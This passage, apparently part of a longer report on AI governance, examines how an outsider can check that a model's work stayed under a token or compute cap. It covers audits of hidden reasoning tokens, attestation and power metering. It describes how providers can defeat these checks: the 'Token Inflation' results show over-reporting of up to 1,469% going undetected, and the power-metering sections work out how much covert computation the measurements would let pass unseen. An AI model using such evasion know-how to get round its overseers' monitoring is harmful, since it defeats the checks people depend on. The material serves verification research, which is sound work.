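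The size of the gap should depend on how far the model tends to overshoot, which the developer has to measure. Keeping the counter outside the conversation also saves money. Anthropic warns that updating the remaining budget on every request means the text no longer matches the stored cache, so the server has to process it again.

In *BOSS* (2026), software plans how to use the token budget as well as enforcing it. Each question gets a hard budget that covers the prompts and answers of every call. Before a call, the software checks that the prompt and the longest permitted answer will fit. It then chooses to return its current answer, generate another, or use the remaining tokens to compare the answers it has. This suits mathematics and multiple-choice questions, where the software can extract a complete answer after each call. A half-finished program is harder to return, so a coding agent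 would need to save working versions as it goes.

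## Whether an outsider can check that a cap was kept

A developer can enforce a cap with a counter in its own software, but a regulator or a customer can't read that counter. They see only the prompt, the answer and the numbers the provider reports.

*Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) prints the usage record for one request to OpenAI's o4-mini. It lists 130 prompt tokens and 2,950 output tokens, of which 2,624 were hidden reasoning. The customer can recount the prompt and the 326 tokens of visible answer with a public tokenizer, but has only the record's figure for the hidden reasoning, which makes up 89% of the output.

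This share is not unusual. In four of OpenAI's reasoning models, Sun and colleagues measured 25 to 46 hidden tokens for every visible token. They also note that the count varies when the same prompt is sent again, so a customer can't verify a reported count by repeating the request. *IMMACULATE* (2026), a proposal for auditing AI providers, points out that a false count leaves no trace in the answer.

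Outsiders know even less about the hardware. *When Verification Is Not Agreement* (2026), which used models hosted by other companies, reports 3,494 requests, about 5.44 million tokens and a bill of about $5. It could not report which chips ran the models or for how long.

### Three audits of hidden reasoning

A provider that charges by the token earns more if it reports more tokens, and researchers have designed several audits to catch this.

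In *CoIn* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2025), the provider commits to its hidden reasoning before the audit begins. It divides the reasoning into blocks and computes a numerical fingerprint of each token. It turns each fingerprint into a hash, a short code that changes if any of the data changes. The provider hashes these codes together in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, until one code remains, and gives that code to the auditor. For the 2,624 tokens above, the tree of codes has 12 levels. When the auditor picks a token, the provider must supply its fingerprint and 12 codes from the tree, and the auditor uses them to recalculate the final code. If the provider has changed anything since committing, the result won't match the code the auditor already has.

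The provider could still commit to padding tokens, so CoIn also uses small neural networks to score how well the sampled tokens fit their block and how relevant the block is to the answer. In its designers' tests, the audit detected up to 94.7% of inflated reports, but 40.1% when only a tenth of the tokens were fake.

PALACE, a later audit from the same research group, needs no commitments. Wang and colleagues train a small language model to predict the amount of hidden reasoning from the prompt and the answer, using examples the provider supplies. They count a prediction as correct if it is within 33% of the true number, so anything from about 1,760 to 3,490 would count as correct for the o4-mini request. In a result they highlight, 63.81% of predictions met this standard, which is too imprecise to settle a dispute over a single request.

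*Auditing Pay-Per-Token in Large Language Models* (Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2025) proposes a statistical test for over-reported token counts. In the version that later researchers examined, the auditor can read the reasoning but doesn't know how the provider split it into tokens ("the" could be one token or three). The auditor sends a series of requests, compares each reported count with an estimate of the honest count, and keeps a running score that tends to grow only if the provider over-reports. At the usual setting, the auditor accuses the provider once the score passes 20, a threshold meant to limit the chance of accusing an honest provider to 5%.

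Hoque, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Token Inflation*, tested all three audits against a provider that was trying to overcharge.

| Audit | What it checks | Evidence the provider controls | Over-reporting that went undetected |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoIn | Whether the hidden reasoning looks relevant | The reasoning it submits | 1,469% on average |
| PALACE | Whether the count fits a predicted length | The answer and the training examples | 247% on average |
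| Statistical test | Whether the counts are plausible in total | The counts | 50.85% over 1,000 requests |

The most successful of eight attacks on CoIn inflated the token count by 1,469%, which would turn an honest $100 bill into $1,569. The least successful inflated it by 537%. The 50.85% figure is more surprising because the auditor could read all the reasoning and Artola Velasco and colleagues describe their test as guaranteed to detect misreporting.

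Hoque and colleagues attribute these failures to a weakness the audits share. Each audit checks something related to the token count, such as relevance, using material the provider controls. It helps if the auditor chooses part of the test only after the provider has committed to its evidence. For CoIn, this cut the share of fabricated reasoning blocks that passed from 73% to at most 28%. The study covers only three audits, so it doesn't show that a sound one is impossible, but the same weakness would affect any audit that estimates a count from the provider's material.

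### Reports that are too low

All three audits look for providers that report more tokens than they used. Someone who sets a cap for safety is concerned that a provider will report fewer. If the cap is 100,000 tokens, the provider might use 500,000 and report 90,000.

CoIn wouldn't catch this. The provider could commit to only 90,000 of the tokens it generated, and they would pass the relevance check because they are real. PALACE could flag a count far below its prediction, but it predicts the typical count for a given question and answer. If such questions usually take 90,000 tokens, a report of 90,000 looks normal even when this run took five times as many.

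The statistical test carries over best to checking a cap. Hoque and colleagues suggest that a two-sided version could help detect counts that are too low, though it would need careful calibration to avoid false accusations against honest providers. It would still compare the count only with the reasoning the auditor can read, so it couldn't detect reasoning the provider leaves out.

Evidence that a provider did certain work shows that it did at least that much computation, but not that it stayed under a cap, because it may have done other work as well. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper, therefore separates two jobs for a verifier, checking that the declared uses of computing hardware are accurate and checking that there are no undeclared uses.

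### Running the model again

A verifier with a copy of the model can check declared work by repeating some of it. The results rarely match exactly, because chips round numbers at each step and the order of the steps depends on how busy the server is. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which one prompt produced 80 different outputs over 1,000 runs, even though the software always picked the most likely token.

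An outsider can check that a cap was kept using TOPLOC, a method from early 2025 that compares fingerprints of the model's internal numbers. The provider records the 128 largest values in the model's final hidden layer and where they occurred. The verifier runs the finished text through its own copy of the model and checks that its values are close to the provider's. Because the text already exists, the verifier can process all of it in parallel, as in prefill. The fingerprints take 258 bytes per 32 tokens, according to *TOPLOC* (2025), or about 0.8 megabytes for 100,000 tokens.

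*INTELLECT-2* (2025) describes a reasoning model whose developers used TOPLOC because they generated training text on computers they didn't control. It reports that checking was up to 100 times faster than generating, and that checking only a random sample could save more time. The computers' owners didn't know which batches would be sampled, and they lost rewards if they cheated.

The TOPLOC paper reports that its method caught every change to the model, prompt or numerical precision in its tests. Karvonen and colleagues found that TOPLOC couldn't reliably detect smaller changes such as quantization. In their own method, Token-DiFR, the provider and the verifier use the same random seed, the number that determines the random choices between tokens. More than 98% of tokens then match exactly, and 300 tokens are enough to distinguish a 4-bit version of a model from the original almost perfectly.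 The method adds no overhead for the provider.

Another limitation of fingerprints like TOPLOC's is that they show only that the model could have processed the text, not that it wrote it. Both Karvonen and colleagues and *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) describe this limitation, which a shared seed mostly removes.

It could also expose some under-reporting. Suppose a provider secretly generates ten answers and returns the best. If the verifier assigned the seed in advance, only one of the ten used it, so the returned answer will usually fail the check. The check works only if the verifier sees the whole prompt and all the reasoning, and it misses hidden work that doesn't affect this answer, such as a search whose results the provider saves for later.

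Anyone with enough chips can already check whether an open model stayed within its cap. To allow the same check on a closed model, the developer would have to give the weights and the hidden reasoning to a verifier it trusts.

### Proofs of inference

A cryptographic proof can show that a particular model produced an answer, without revealing the model's weights. The provider first publishes a commitment to the weights, which works like the final code in CoIn. It then attaches a proof to each answer that the committed model computed it. The verifier can check this proof much faster than the provider can create it.

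Creating the proofs is very slow. For a 13-billion-parameter model, one 2024 system took about 803 seconds to prove each token, or roughly 18 days for an answer of 2,000 tokens. *zkComposer* (2026) reports that, in a test, another system took 147.7 seconds to prove 64 tokens, about 1,560 times as long as the same machine took to generate the response.

Providers can save time by proving only a sample. *Seal, Then Sample* (Lim and Yong, 2026) divides a run of Llama-2-70B into 163 chunks. The provider commits to the values that pass between chunks, then proves the first and last chunks and three others chosen at random. This took 21 minutes, and checking the proof took 46 seconds. The random choice has to come from outside the provider and after the commitment, for the same reason as in CoIn.

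The drawback is low coverage. If one of the 161 middle chunks is false, a single audit has a 3/161 (1.9%) chance of including it. It would take 37 independent audits to reach a 50% chance of including it at least once, and 160 to reach 95%.

Full proofs are getting faster, however. *FlashProve-Next* (2026) describes a system that proves a 4-bit version of a mixture-of-experts model with 400 billion parameters. The proof takes about 72 times the time per chip that an ordinary server needs for prefill, and the provider has to disclose the model's architecture. We can't compare 72 directly with 1,560 because the baselines differ, but proving a model this large at all is a big advance. The method is still far too slow to use on every request. *Beyond Training* (2026), a review of ways to govern inference, classes such proofs as "Requires R&D" and found that none of the four vendors it examined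 offered them.

Even a complete proof that took little compute to produce would cover only the declared computation. Lim and Yong state that proving every chunk would still not prove how much physical computation took place. A verifier could use the proof to calculate nominal FLOPs for the answer, but the provider could have run the model many more times without proving those runs.

### Signed statements from hardware

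Attestation is the most direct way for an outsider to check that a hard cap is in place. It works as follows:

1. When a server starts, its hardware calculates a hash of the software it loads.
2. The hardware signs the hash with a key that the outsider can trace back to the manufacturer.
3. The outsider compares the hash with that of a program they have already inspected.

If the inspected program counts tokens and stops at 100,000, the outsider knows that this server loaded a program with that limit.

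Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud already offered H100s with attestation in 2025, according to *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025). Those chips didn't encrypt their own memory or the direct links between chips. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips protect the model and the text in both places, according to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026). The protection slows the service somewhat. Earlier tests cited in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) found lower throughput in protected mode and traced much of the delay to moving data between the processor and the AI chip.

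Signing token counts also adds little processing time. *Where Did My Tokens Go?* (2026) presents a billing system with signed receipts that adds 54 to 66 milliseconds of processing per request, plus about 13 milliseconds to settle the bill. But its guarantee depends on the evidence behind each receipt being authentic, because a signature only shows who issued a count and can't show that the count is right.

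Hoque and colleagues consider a meter that only counts tokens inside protected hardware, while the model runs elsewhere. This establishes how many tokens a visible text contains. For hidden reasoning, however, the meter can count only what the provider sends it, so a provider can under-report by sending less. To prevent this, the model has to run inside the protected hardware with the counter.

Even then, the outsider has to trust the chip's manufacturer and whoever inspected the program. For a model that loops its layers, the inspector would have to confirm that the program counts the loops. Attestation covers only the server that produced the statement, so it doesn't show that any other chips the provider has were idle.

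### Metering the chips

To rule out work on other chips, a verifier has to account for every chip. Baker and colleagues describe a way to do this using sensors outside the chips. The verifier re-runs a sample of the declared work, estimates how much computation all of it should have taken, and compares that with an estimate based on the sensor readings. Chips also have internal counters that measure how busy they are, but the operator controls both the chips and the software that reads the counters. Kimpson, Baker and Graham note in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) that the tamper-resistant counters a verifier would need don't exist yet.

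An operator can't easily falsify a power meter that the verifier has installed on the cable. The difficulty is that the energy cost of an operation varies with the number format, the chip's voltage and even the numbers being multiplied. Kimpson and colleagues work out how much hidden computation this uncertainty allows. As a share of the machine's capacity, the energy reading leaves room for up to

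h × (r_high − r_low) / r_hidden

plus a smaller amount for uncertainty about idle power and cooling. Here h is the share of capacity that the operator declares, r_high and r_low are the most and least energy that a declared operation could take, and r_hidden is the least that a hidden operation could take. The hidden work also has to fit into the machine's spare time.

Suppose an operator declares half of a machine's capacity, each declared operation takes between 0.8 and 1.2 units of energy, and each hidden one takes at least 0.5. Hidden work could then amount to 0.5 × (1.2 − 0.8) / 0.5, or 40% of capacity.

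On Nvidia's A100 chips, the measured worst case was 116%. This figure can exceed 100% because hidden work might use a faster number format than the declared work. A schedule designed to match the expected energy could hide at least 41%. When the verifier could re-run the declared work under the same conditions and impose further restrictions, the limit fell to 5.9%.

That would be useful for a whole data centre but is very loose for a single task. An A100 can do about 1.1 quintillion 16-bit operations in an hour. Hiding 5.9% of them would let a 70B model process about 470,000 tokens, nearly five times a cap of 100,000. At 116%, the figure is about 9 million tokens.

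Power readings are much better at distinguishing kinds of work. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, clamped a current probe to the supply of one H200 chip and recorded it while it was idle, reading prompts and generating tokens. Software that had learned only these patterns detected all 188 episodes of hidden training on the test day, typically within 3 seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. The test used a small model on a single chip and relied on honest reference recordings. If the operator trained a model while the verifier was making them, the software could miss later training without any sign of a fault.

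*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) looks for signs of training in a whole facility's power use. Large training runs alternate between calculating and exchanging results about once a second, which makes power use rise and fall regularly. In simulations, the method caught at least 96% of training runs that operators had not tried to hide, with a 1% false-alarm rate.

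Neither method would reveal that a model wrote 500,000 tokens instead of 90,000, because the extra work is also inference and looks the same as the permitted work.

Network traffic has a similar limitation. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes limiting the connections between groups of, for example, 128 chips, which would prevent a large training run but leave each group free to run inference. Baker and colleagues also propose devices that intercept data passing between chips and compare it with the declared work. These could give a more detailed record, but nobody has yet solved the technical problems of building and securing them. Their paper is about thousands of chips running for months, which is far more computation than one agent's task.

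### Why chip-hours don't identify a task

Even if these problems were solved and a chip could reliably report its own running time, a verifier would know how many accelerator-hours were used but not which task used them.

Batching makes it hard for an outsider to check a cap on one customer's chip time. In Erdil's economical setup for Llama 3 70B, seven H100s serve 136 streams at once. The serving software tracks which stream belongs to which customer, but the chips' clocks record only that the chips were busy. Splitting an hour's total of seven accelerator-hours equally would give each stream about three minutes, but streams with long contexts use more, so the verifier would have to rely on the provider to divide up the total.

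The verifier could require the provider to reserve chips for one task, which would limit the task's computation to what those chips can do. In an hour, eight H100s can do at most about 29 quintillion 16-bit operations, or about twice as many 8-bit ones. But reserving chips gives up the savings from sharing them, and the task may use only a small fraction of that maximum.

Attested serving software could instead record each request's share. A proof can also distinguish requests that are handled together. Lim and Yong's single proof covers twelve requests, ties each prompt to its own answer, and takes less than a sixth of the time that separate proofs would. Neither the software's record nor the proof would show whether the twelve requests were twelve tasks or parts of one, which depends on where a task begins and ends.

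### What each unit asks a verifier to trust

| Unit | What an outsider can measure alone | What the outsider has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | The visible text | The tokenizer, the model's identity and the count of hidden tokens |
| FLOPs | Nothing directly, for a closed model | The token count and the model's architecture |
| Elapsed time | The wait for an answer | The signals that mark when work starts and stops |
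| Money | Their own payments | The invoices, and that they cover every resource |

A token count means little unless the outsider knows the tokenizer and the model. For a closed model, the best current evidence that a cap was kept would be a count of every token, produced by attested software that runs the model.

An operation count calculated by formula also depends on the architecture. If the developer of a closed model reported half its true number of parameters, the model could do nearly twice the permitted arithmetic on short prompts.

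A cap on wall-clock time requires the least trust, because the outsider can use their own clock. However, they can't see whether the provider began work before the official start or left a process running after the answer arrived. A regulator that controls the machines could check this by watching them power up and shut down, but an ordinary customer can't.

A regulator could check a dollar cap by comparing a customer's payments with the provider's invoices. But a developer that runs its own model on its own chips may have no invoice for the task, so the regulator would have to accept the developer's internal accounts.
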